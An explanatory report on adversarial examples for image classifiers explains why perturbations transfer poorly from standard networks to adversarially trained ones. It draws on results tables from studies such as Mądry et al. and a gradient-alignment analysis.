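# Why adversarial examples transfer poorly between adversarially trained and standard image classifiers

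## What are transfer attacks, and what does adversarial training do?

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels; the label with the highest score is its prediction. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that changes too small to see could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, and that many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including networks that had a different number of layers or were trained on different images.

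An adversarial example transfers when an image altered to fool one network also fools another. This matters for security because an attacker can prepare an image on one network and use it against another whose inner workings are secret. Transfer is common between ordinarily trained networks. It is much weaker from an ordinarily trained network to one that has had adversarial training, a defence in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. Images prepared on an adversarially trained network can still transfer well to ordinarily trained ones.

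Most experiments on the subject use one of two public image collections, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes, and networks often receive them at 224 by 224 pixels.

### How large a change the attacker may make

Anyone can change a classifier's answer by replacing a cat with a dog, so researchers fix in advance which changes count. This set of allowed changes is the threat model. It usually consists of a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change, and a limit on that size, the attack budget, written ε. The change itself, the perturbation δ, is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Two norms dominate:

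$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one.

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software commonly divides these by 255 before passing them to a network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that such an image cannot record differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets each colour value move up or down by at most 8 steps, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128.

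| L-infinity budget | Largest change on the 0–255 scale | Share of the full range | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4 | 1.6% | Robustness tests on ImageNet |
| 8/255 | 8 | 3.1% | Robustness tests on CIFAR-10 |
| 16/255 | 16 | 6.3% | Transfer attacks on ImageNet |

The two smaller budgets are standard in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers. The field chose them so that the correct label should stay the same after any allowed change. Transfer studies often use larger budgets, and the benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) follows common practice in using 16/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that a change of that size can spoil the content of the image, so that many networks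 fail on it even if they share no particular weakness. Some papers omit the denominator and write ε = 8 for 8/255.

L2 budgets are harder to picture because the attacker can concentrate the change in one value or spread it across many. The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the attacker could move one of them by 127 steps or all of them by about 2.3 steps each. Neither this budget nor the L-infinity budget of 8/255 contains the other. A change of 127 steps breaks the L-infinity limit, while moving every value by 8 steps gives an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. When spread evenly, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows less change per value in larger images, about a third of one step in a 224-by-224 colour image.

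### White-box and transfer attacks

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. For image classifiers, the most important part of that knowledge is the gradient, so here a white-box attack means one that uses the gradients of the network it attacks. Black-box attackers don't have these gradients. Some instead send the network many images and work from the scores or labels it returns.

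In a transfer attack, the attacker sends no such queries. They compute the adversarial example on one network, the source model, and then give it to a different network, the target model. Many papers call the source the "surrogate" and the target the "victim".

Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label the attacker chose beforehand, which is much harder to do by merely degrading the image. (The "target" in "targeted" is this label, not the target model.) Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted problem as a search for the smallest L2 change that produces the chosen label. Later work mostly fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging change within it.

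### Projected gradient descent

The basic tool for that search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Ordinary training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. PGD leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the pixels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the L-infinity version the standard attack:

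$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here x^t is the image after t steps, y its correct label, θ the weights and L the loss. The input gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each colour value, how fast the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and α is the step size, so each step moves every value with a non-zero gradient by the same amount. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original image, and implementations also keep all values between 0 and 1.

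For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 and a budget of 8 on a colour scale of 0 to 255. If the attack starts from the unaltered image, a colour value of 100 whose gradient stays positive goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the projection then holds it at 108. If the gradient became negative, the value would start to decrease.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size, because an L-infinity budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. If the loss is roughly linear near the image, it rises most when every value moves by the full ε in the direction that increases it. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, this shifts the output by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε, and they took this as the main reason adversarial examples exist. Their fast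 gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, because real networks are only approximately linear.

The L2 version steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the whole perturbation whenever it exceeds the budget. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen label and lowers the loss instead of raising it. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes every gradient on the source model.

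### Adversarial training

A standard model is a network trained on unaltered images only, to make the average loss as small as possible. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the network, and the outer minimum is training. The attacker chooses the perturbation after the weights are set, and so can fit it to them. The training radius ε limits the size of perturbations during training and can differ from the attack budget in a later test.

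Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD stands in for it. One training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the training radius and run PGD from there against the network as it currently stands, with the weights fixed.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, still using the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
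4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss, discard the perturbed images and draw the next batch.

The perturbations have to be recomputed for each batch because the network changes after every update. Goodfellow and colleagues already did this, though they used the single-step attack and mixed in the loss on clean images. The random starting point is needed because without it, as the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes, training can flatten the loss exactly at the usual starting points while leaving it steep nearby.

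Step 3 relies on Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation which implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither holds here, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss fell steadily in practice. The quality of the inner attack matters a lot. When they trained at a large radius with only the single-step attack, the network overfitted to that attack's examples and had no resistance to PGD.

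With seven PGD steps per batch, adversarial training needs roughly eight times as many passes through the network as standard training. Some variants need less computation, including "free" adversarial training, which reuses each pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used it to train 36 architectures.

In this report, a robust model is a network that can withstand many white-box attacks within its training radius because of adversarial training. "Weakly robust" and "strongly robust" describe models trained with a small or large radius. These terms mean little unless the radius and norm are given, since a network trained at 4/255 may fail badly at 16/255.

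### Measures of success

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows. Researchers can't check every perturbation, so they run strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. As Croce and colleagues explain, this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors. Their ranking uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run one after another.

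Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with standard ones. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the most robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best standard model. The robust model's accuracy under attack is 75.28%, so white-box attacks make it misclassify about a fifth of the images it had classified correctly.

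The attack success rate is the share of images on which the attack achieves its goal, but studies count different images. Wang, Ge and colleagues divide the target's errors by the total number of adversarial images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues keep only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack. In *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) call the fooling rate the most popular measure. It counts only examples that have already fooled the source. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) applies both restrictions so that the models' accuracy and the strength of the attack on the source don't distort the comparison. Awad and colleagues report the target's accuracy on the adversarial images, where a lower figure means stronger transfer.

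To separate a target's general toughness from its resistance to one particular source, Wang, Zheng and colleagues also compute a normalised transfer rate:

$$\text{normalised transfer rate} = \frac{\text{success of the transfer attack on the target}}{\text{success of a white-box attack on the same target}}$$

A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. A robust target classifies 700 of 1,000 clean images correctly. The attacker uses a second robust model as the source, which also gets those 700 right, and fools it on 350 of them. Of those 350 altered images, 140 also fool the target. No other altered image does, and the target still misclassifies the 300 images it originally got wrong. A white-box attack on the target, with the same budget, fools it on 280 of the 700.

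| What the study reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Target's errors on all images | (300 + 140) / 1,000 | 44% |
| Success on images that both models first got right | 140 / 700 | 20% |
| Success on those of the 700 that fooled the source | 140 / 350 | 40% |
| Normalised transfer rate | 20% / 40% | 50% |

The first figure would have been 30% even with no attack. The 20% is the useful number for someone protecting the target, because it means the target misclassifies one in five of the images it had classified correctly once the transferred attack is applied. The 50% is more useful for studying whether the two networks share weaknesses, because it means the transferred attack succeeds half as often as an attack with full access to the target. However, a poorly run white-box attack makes the denominator of this ratio too small, which makes the transfer look better than it is.

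### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, and call it useful if that number correlates with the correct label. A robust feature, such as the outline of an animal might be, stays useful under the worst perturbation within the threat model. A non-robust feature predicts the label on clean images, but a small perturbation can cancel or reverse the correlation. Adversarial examples need not depend on non-robust features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that instead exploit a quirk of one network's weights "adversarial bugs".

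### The four pairings

Source and target can each be standard or robust, which gives four pairings:

- **Standard source, standard target.** This is the classic case, in which neither network has had adversarial training.
- **Standard source, robust target.** The attacker works with an ordinary network, and the defender has used adversarial training.
- **Robust source, standard target.** The attacker deliberately computes the perturbation on an adversarially trained network. The source's training radius is an important variable here.
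- **Robust source, robust target.** Both networks have had adversarial training, possibly for different norms or radii.

Awad and colleagues write each pairing with an arrow from source to target, so "AT→ST" means an adversarially trained source and a standard target. The order matters because an attack that transfers from one network to another may fail in the opposite direction.

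## How much do attacks transfer in each direction?

Mądry and colleagues measured all four pairings on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and later studies have tested the pattern in their appendix table. They used two ResNets, a common type of image classifier, one with layers ten times as wide as the other. They trained each design on clean images, on images altered with the single-step attack, and on images altered with PGD. Every source and target started from its own random weights, so even two networks with the same design and training ended up different. They chose similar designs because they expected attacks to transfer most easily between such networks.

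### The four pairings on CIFAR-10

The attack was seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, which was also the training radius of the robust networks. These are the results for the wide networks, with the damage from a white-box attack on the same target for comparison:

| Source → target | Target's clean accuracy | Accuracy after the transferred attack | Points lost | Points lost to a white-box attack |
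|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard → standard | 95.2% | 0.0% | 95.2 | 91.1 |
| Standard → robust | 87.3% | 86.0% | 1.3 | 37.3 |
| Robust → standard | 95.2% | 79.7% | 15.5 | 91.1 |
| Robust → robust | 87.3% | 64.2% | 23.1 | 37.3 |

Perturbations made on one standard network caused another to misclassify essentially every image. Perturbations from a standard network caused a robust network to make only about 130 more errors on 10,000 test images.

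The robust network's general resistance to attack cannot explain why attacks from a standard network transfer so poorly to it. A white-box attack with the same budget lowers its accuracy to 50.0%, so perturbations that fool it exist for more than a third of the test images. PGD on a standard network almost never finds them. It causes less than 4% of the white-box attack's accuracy drop, while PGD on a second robust network causes 62%.

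In the table, the attack transferred between standard networks caused more errors than the white-box attack, which left 4.1% of images correctly classified. An attacker with the target's own gradients should do at least as well as one without them, so the white-box attack probably got stuck on a few images.

Attacks transfer weakly between standard and robust networks in both directions, but much more weakly from standard to robust. Adversarial examples from a robust source lowered the standard target's accuracy by 15.5 points, about twelve times the drop that examples from a standard source caused in the robust target. This is probably because perturbations from a standard network rely mostly on non-robust features, which a robust target has learned to ignore, while a standard target still responds to some of the features a robust source uses. Even so, 15.5 points is only 17% of the drop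 a white-box attack causes in that standard network, and examples from a standard source would have been far more effective against it.

The same table covers the small networks and the pairs that mix sizes. In points lost, the results are:

| Source → target | Wide → wide | Small → small | Small → wide | Wide → small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard → standard | 95.2 | 86.1 | 84.3 | 91.3 |
| Standard → robust | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
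| Robust → standard | 15.5 | 20.9 | 16.1 | 17.1 |
| Robust → robust | 23.1 | 21.7 | 15.2 | 14.2 |

When the two networks differ in width, the standard-to-robust loss barely changes, but the robust-to-robust loss falls to about 15 points, slightly below the robust-to-standard loss for the same sizes. So the robust-to-robust advantage among the wide networks depends partly on their sharing a design.

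Mądry and colleagues also concluded that attacks transfer less when networks are larger. In transfers between two robust networks, the target kept 64.2% accuracy when both were wide and 57.7% when both were small. But the wide target was also more accurate on clean images (87.3% against 79.4%). It lost slightly more points than the small one (23.1 against 21.7), and the two losses are nearly the same share of clean accuracy. Most of the apparent benefit of size here therefore comes from higher clean accuracy.

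The single-step attack produces the same pattern as PGD. For the wide networks, the losses were 73.9 points from standard to standard, 1.7 from standard to robust, 14.6 from robust to standard and 20.3 from robust to robust.

Mądry's group then tested a robust network publicly in the *cifar10 challenge* (2017). They released the training code, the architecture and a robust network trained with them, but kept the weights of a second robust network secret. Anyone could submit adversarial images within a budget of 8/255. Images made with PGD on the public robust network reduced the secret network's accuracy to 63.39%, while images made with a single-step attack on a public standard network reduced it to 85.23%. Both were the organisers' opening entries, and the leaderboard for transfer attacks lists no outside entry that beat the PGD attack. After the group released the secret weights, 20-step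 PGD on the secret network reduced its accuracy to 47.04%.

### Networks trained against a single-step attack

In the same year, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, reported that iterative attacks stay strong on an unseen network only when both networks are undefended or both are defended. They trained 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, some normally and some with single-step adversarial training, and attacked them with a budget of 16/255. Their iterative attack works like PGD but always starts from the unaltered image. The table gives the target's accuracy after each attack:

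| Source → target | Single-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended → undefended | 16.2% | 2.7% |
| Undefended → defended | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Defended → undefended | 31.6% | 60.1% |
| Defended → defended | 82.7% | 28.5% |

The iterative column supports their statement, but "strong" is relative because the target still misclassified at least 40% of the images in the mixed pairings, at twice the perturbation budget Mądry and colleagues used. Na and colleagues explained the result by comparing the perturbations. They found that iterative perturbations from two separately trained defended networks correlated more with each other than with those from an undefended network.

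In the single-step column, attacks from defended sources are the weakest against defended targets. Na and colleagues suggest that single-step training changes the gradient at the clean image so that it points towards weaker adversarial examples. An attack that follows only this first gradient then does little harm, while an iterative attack can still find stronger examples. Mądry and colleagues report a more extreme case. When attacks were transferred between two wide networks with single-step training, accuracy was 92.2% under the single-step attack, above the clean accuracy of 90.3%, and 0.0% under PGD.

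The defended networks in this experiment were not robust in the usual sense, which limits how far the finding reaches. Training used perturbations of up to 16/255, but a 110-layer network trained in the same way kept only 59.4% accuracy under a white-box iterative attack at 2/255, and 9.2% at 4/255. Such networks can still resist attacks transferred from standard ones, so this resistance is not evidence of real robustness. In Mądry and colleagues' table, the wide network with single-step training kept 56.5% accuracy against PGD from a standard source, even though white-box PGD defeated it completely.

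The strong transfer between defended networks also weakened when Na and colleagues used deeper ones. At 20 layers, attacks from a defended source left the defended target with 28.5% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for an undefended source. At 110 layers the figures were 73.2% and 70.5%, so attacks from the undefended source were slightly stronger. When they swapped the roles of source and target, attacks from the defended source were stronger again, at 72.7% against 80.5%, but the gap was much smaller than in the 20-layer networks. They attribute the change to larger networks having more ways to fit the data, which makes two training runs more likely to reach different solutions. Networks that start from the same weights also tend to share more adversarial examples, so it is important that both studies used independent starts.

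### Transfer among different defences

*NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested transfer across a more varied group of CIFAR-10 networks. Some had adversarial training, others used different defences, such as randomly switching off parts of the network or re-encoding the pixel values before the network receives them, and two had no defence. For each source network, Li and colleagues took 1,000 images that it classified correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards, and tried the altered images on every other network. They did this for both a white-box attack that approximates the gradient where a defence obscures it and their own attack, NATTACK, which needs only a network's outputs.

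They arranged the success rates in what they call a confusion table, with sources as rows and targets as columns. The table was asymmetric for both attacks because examples transferred more easily from defended networks to undefended ones than the reverse. This agrees with the gap between 15.5 and 1.3 points in Mądry and colleagues' experiment. Na and colleagues' two figures for mixed pairings, 55.8% and 60.1%, are much closer, and their order reversed when they exchanged the networks. A likely reason is that single-step training had given their defended networks little robustness.

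The defended networks use several different techniques, so the most informative comparison is among networks with the same architecture. One undefended network shared its architecture with three defended ones. This helped its adversarial examples transfer comparatively well to the two without adversarial training, but they had very low success on the third, which combined adversarial training with re-encoded pixels.

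Li and colleagues also concluded that attacks transfer poorly between defended networks, which seems to contradict Na and colleagues. The results differ mainly because Na and colleagues tested pairs with the same defence, while Li and colleagues mostly paired networks with different ones. Even between different defences, examples from two of Li and colleagues' adversarially trained networks transferred fairly well, though those two networks resisted attacks from the others.

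### Larger experiments

These early results come from few networks. Each cell in Mądry and colleagues' table comes from one source and one target, so the table doesn't show how much the figure would vary with another pair. Na and colleagues' results give a rough idea of this variation. When they swapped source and target, their mixed-pairing results changed by about five points at 20 layers, and by ten in one case at 110 layers. Variation of that size would not hide the difference between standard-to-standard and standard-to-robust transfer, but it could easily change the order of the robust-to-standard and robust-to-robust pairings, which were less than eight points apart.

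The complete failure of the standard target is also due in large part to the matched designs and small images. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that plain PGD on a standard ResNet-50 fooled standard networks of other designs on only 2.8% of images on average. Transfer between a standard and a robust network of the same design was still asymmetric, with attacks succeeding on 0.4% of images from standard to robust and 5.6% from robust to standard.

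Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran the experiment at a much larger scale. They applied nine attacks, most of them designed specifically to transfer, to 78 CIFAR-10 targets at 8/255, and did the same for 85 ImageNet targets at 4/255. Their defended models came from RobustBench. For defended sources they used the least robust, the median and the most robust model available. With the median one, the average losses on CIFAR-10 compare with the 2017 figures as follows:

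| Source → target | Mądry and colleagues, wide networks | Fenaux and colleagues, average over attacks and targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard → standard | 95.2 | 71.4 |
| Standard → robust | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Robust → standard | 15.5 | 20.9 |
| Robust → robust | 23.1 | 9.0 |

Standard-to-robust transfer is by far the weakest, as it was on ImageNet, where it lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Robust-to-standard transfer is now stronger than robust-to-robust, the reverse of the order on ImageNet. This is partly due to one attack, LGV, which continues to train the source at a high learning rate before computing any perturbation. Fenaux and colleagues think this can undo the source's adversarial training, in which case the source is no longer really robust. LGV alone lowered the standard targets' accuracy by 85.9 points. Without it, the averages are 12.7 points for robust to standard and 9.3 for robust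 to robust, a small enough gap that a different choice of attacks could reverse the order.

A larger perturbation budget can change the ranking further. Awad and colleagues found that, at 16/255 on ImageNet, attacks from robust sources lowered even standard targets' accuracy more than attacks from standard sources did, to an average of 26.6% compared with 32.9%. Their attack and architectures also differed from those used in 2017, so the budget may not be the only cause.

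Newer defences limit how much damage a transferred attack can do to a robust target. Under 20-step PGD, Mądry and colleagues' wide robust network lost 41.5 points of accuracy, falling to 45.8%. A more recent model, ranked seventh for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, loses 24.3 points under the strongest attack listed for it, falling from 93.24% to 68.94%. In 2017, the attack transferred between the two wide robust networks lowered accuracy by 23.1 points. The same loss on the newer model would be almost as large as the loss from the best known white-box attack.

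## Why do perturbations made on standard networks rarely fool adversarially trained ones?

Adversarial training lowers the highest loss that any perturbation within the training radius can cause. A perturbation computed on another network is one of these perturbations if it stays within the radius, so it can't do more harm than the worst of them:

$$L(\theta_T,\, x+\delta_S,\, y)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta_T,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

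Here θ_T are the target's weights and δ_S is the perturbation computed on the source. The inequality holds for every source and attack method, but not for budgets larger than ε or for perturbations limited in another norm. Training lowers the right-hand side only on the training images, so new images benefit only as far as the robustness carries over to them.

Transfer attacks from standard networks do far less damage than the bound allows, and the bound doesn't explain why. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results showed this gap, and it is wider on ImageNet. With a budget of 4/255, Wang and colleagues fooled a robust ResNet-50 on 32.2% of images when they ran PGD on that network itself, but on only 0.4% when they used perturbations made on a standard ResNet-50, a normalised transfer rate of about 1%.

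Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times from random points around the same image and reached many different perturbations, roughly at right angles to one another. Their final losses were similar, and much higher than the loss at a random point. An attacker therefore has many harmful perturbations to choose from, but needs some information about the target to find one. Another robust network provides more of that information than a standard network, which provides very little. Awad and colleagues found that robust targets lose more accuracy to attacks from robust sources than to attacks from standard ones.

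### Gradient size and direction

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the damage from the input gradients of the two networks. Close to an image, a network's loss is roughly linear, so a small perturbation δ changes the target's loss by about δ · g_T, where g_T is the target's input gradient. The attacker doesn't have g_T and uses the source's gradient g_S instead. With an L2 budget of ε, the perturbation that raises the source's linearised loss the most is a step of length ε along g_S:

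$$\delta_S = \varepsilon\,\frac{g_S}{\|g_S\|_2}$$

Putting this step into the target's linearised loss gives

$$\Delta L_T \;\approx\; \varepsilon\,\frac{g_S\cdot g_T}{\|g_S\|_2} \;=\; \varepsilon\,\|g_T\|_2\,\cos\varphi$$

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. The rise in the target's loss is the budget times the length of the target's gradient times the cosine. In a white-box attack the two gradients are the same and the cosine is 1, so the rise is ε‖g_T‖₂.

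A smaller target gradient weakens white-box and transfer attacks by the same factor, so it can't explain why transfer attacks do less damage than white-box ones. In this approximation, the ratio of transfer damage to white-box damage is cos φ, where φ is the angle between the perturbation and the target's gradient, so the difference must come from the perturbation's direction.

The length of the source's gradient cancels out, and the cosine is the same in both directions, so any difference between the two directions of transfer must come from the length of the target's gradient, which is greater in a standard network. This fits the earlier finding that attacks transfer more easily from robust to standard networks than the other way. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, likewise attribute uneven transfer between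 two models of the same architecture to differences in gradient norms.

Most experiments on the subject use an L-infinity budget, where the attacker moves every colour value by ε in the direction of the source gradient's sign. The same substitution then gives

$$\Delta L_T \;\approx\; \varepsilon\,\|g_T\|_1\,(2a-1)$$

The L1 norm ‖g_T‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the target's gradient, and a is the share of that sum at colour values where the two gradients have the same sign. If a is 50%, the changes that raise the loss cancel those that lower it, and the loss does not change. If a is 55%, the transferred step has a tenth of the white-box effect.

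### Tests of the formula

Demontis and colleagues tested both quantities on small classifiers. One task was to tell handwritten eights from nines in MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of digits. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each source on 5,900 different ones, attacked 1,000 test images with L2 budgets of up to 5, and repeated everything ten times. The classifiers included linear models, support vector machines, small neural networks and random forests. They trained a more complex and a less complex version of each type, mostly by varying regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small.

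For every type of model that could be attacked with gradients, the less complex version had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under a white-box attack. Pairs of models with higher alignment, the cosine between their input gradients, had more similar perturbations, and the error rate under a transfer attack was closer to the rate under a white-box attack. Both correlations were statistically significant.

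The results also held for an Android malware classifier that uses yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a given permission. The attacker could add up to 30 features per app but not remove any, so that the malware would keep working.

They also found a third influence that the formula leaves out, which is how much the loss of a given type of source changes when it is retrained on a different sample of the same data. If the loss changes a lot, PGD can settle on a peak in the loss that exists only in that one network, and the resulting perturbations transferred less well. Less complex sources had more stable losses and were usually the better choice for an attacker.

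These experiments used regularisation, not adversarial training, and Demontis and colleagues warn that gradient sizes are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. Evidence about adversarial training itself has to come from larger image classifiers. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the L1 norm of the input gradient on 10,000 ImageNet images for standard and robust networks with the same architecture:

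| Architecture | Standard network | Robust network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 57 | 53 |
| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37 | 104 |
| Swin-L | 2,408 | 34 | 71 |

Swin is a family of transformer-based image classifiers. Within a single network, the norm was also larger on vulnerable images than on others. In the robust ResNet-50, the norm averaged 12 on images where ten-step PGD failed and 87 where it succeeded.

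A perturbation can fool a network with a large gradient even when it is very poorly aligned with that gradient. Suppose a perturbation of 4/255, on colour values from 0 to 1, raises each network's loss by only 5% as much as a white-box attack of the same size. Under a linear approximation, with the norms in the table, the loss rises by about 2.4 in the standard ResNet-50 and about 0.04 in the robust one. Because the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, that probability falls by about 90% in the standard network and about 4% in the robust one. The linear approximation is crude for a network as steep as the standard one, but even a large error would leave a clear difference between the two.

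Wang and colleagues reduced each network's input gradient to a map that marks every colour value as +1 or −1 according to the gradient's sign, or as 0 if the gradient's magnitude is below a small threshold. They then averaged the cosine between pairs of maps over 100 images. The average was positive between robust networks and near zero between standard and robust ones, as the direction account predicts, but it was also near zero between standard networks of different designs. Poor alignment therefore can't be the whole difference between standard and robust targets. A standard target's large gradient can make up for some of the misalignment.

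The near-zero cosine between standard networks also fits the weak transfer between them in the same study. Networks with the same design are probably better aligned. Mądry and colleagues found that two standard MNIST networks that differed only in their random starting weights had somewhat correlated gradients for the same image, but not for unrelated images.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues provide further evidence that adversarial training changes the gradient's direction. They correlated the logarithm of the absolute gradient at each pixel with the logarithm of the edge strength there. The correlation was −0.44 in a standard Swin-B, whose gradient was largest in flat areas such as sky, and +0.57 in the adversarially trained version, whose gradient was largest along edges. An L2 attack on the standard network would therefore put much of its perturbation where the robust network hardly responds.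 An L-infinity attack also changes edge pixels by the full ε, but it takes the sign of each change from the standard network's gradient, which is small at edges and may differ in sign from the robust network's.

Experiments that directly alter the gradients support the idea that they cause these effects. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B only on clean images and penalized the gradient's L1 norm, it kept 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and 0% for standard training. The penalty applied only to the gradients' size, yet the gradients also came to follow edges in the image, with a correlation of +0.57. When they instead rewarded gradients for following edges, without penalizing their size, robust accuracy reached 35.0%. Size and direction therefore seem to change together in practice, even though the formula separates them.

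Those experiments measured white-box robustness. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) found that attacks transfer less well between independently trained networks of similar architecture as the networks' gradients become less similar. It proposed training a new network so that its gradients are at right angles to those of a reference network. Adam and colleagues trained pairs of networks jointly and also concluded that the angle between their gradients is fundamental to transfer.

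### A worked example

The gradient account leaves open why adversarial training would turn the gradient at all. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, give a simple model of data in which the reason is easy to see. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise.
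- Many weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a small mean of η times the label.

With 900 weak features and η = 0.1, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The average of all 900 still has a mean of 0.1 times the label, but averaging independent values shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/30, or 0.033. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that returns the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time. The strong feature alone would give 95%, so using the weak features improves accuracy in standard training.

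An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can fool the averaging classifier by subtracting 0.2 times the label from each weak feature, which moves each one by a fifth of its standard deviation. If the label is +1, the average of the weak features then has a mean of −0.1 instead of +0.1. The standard deviation of the average doesn't change, so the classifier is right only 0.13% of the time.

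The attacker then gives the same altered examples to two other classifiers:

| Target | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Another standard classifier that averages the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| A robust classifier that uses only the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples may transfer between standard networks because classifiers trained on separate samples of the same data rely on the same weak features. Shifting those features therefore fools all of them. The robust classifier gives these features no weight, so the attack has no effect on it.

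Adversarial training removes the weak features because, at a training radius of 0.2, the perturbed weak features point on average to the wrong label, so any positive weight on them raises the training loss. The strong feature moves only from 1 to 0.8, or from −1 to −0.8, and keeps its sign. A smaller radius might not have this effect. At 0.05, the average of the weak features would still have the correct sign 93.3% of the time, so a weakly robust classifier could gain by keeping them and would remain vulnerable to part of the attack made on the standard network.

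The example also matches the formula. The standard classifier's gradient lies only along the weak features and the robust classifier's only along the strong one, so the cosine between them is zero. If we rescale the standard classifier's average so that its typical value is 1, like the strong feature's, the L1 norm of its gradient is 10, compared with 1 for the robust classifier.

In this model, a change of 0.2 cannot reduce the robust classifier's accuracy, whereas real robust networks lose a lot of accuracy to white-box attacks. To make the model more realistic, suppose that the strong feature is faint in one image out of five, with a value of 0.1 or −0.1 instead of 1 or −1. A white-box attack can now reverse the feature's sign in those images, which lowers the robust classifier's accuracy from 95% to 76%. The perturbation from the standard, averaging classifier still does not reduce the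 robust classifier's accuracy, because the averaging classifier gives no weight to the strong feature and its gradient therefore leaves that feature unchanged.

I chose the two classifiers by hand here, so it matters whether training would actually produce them.

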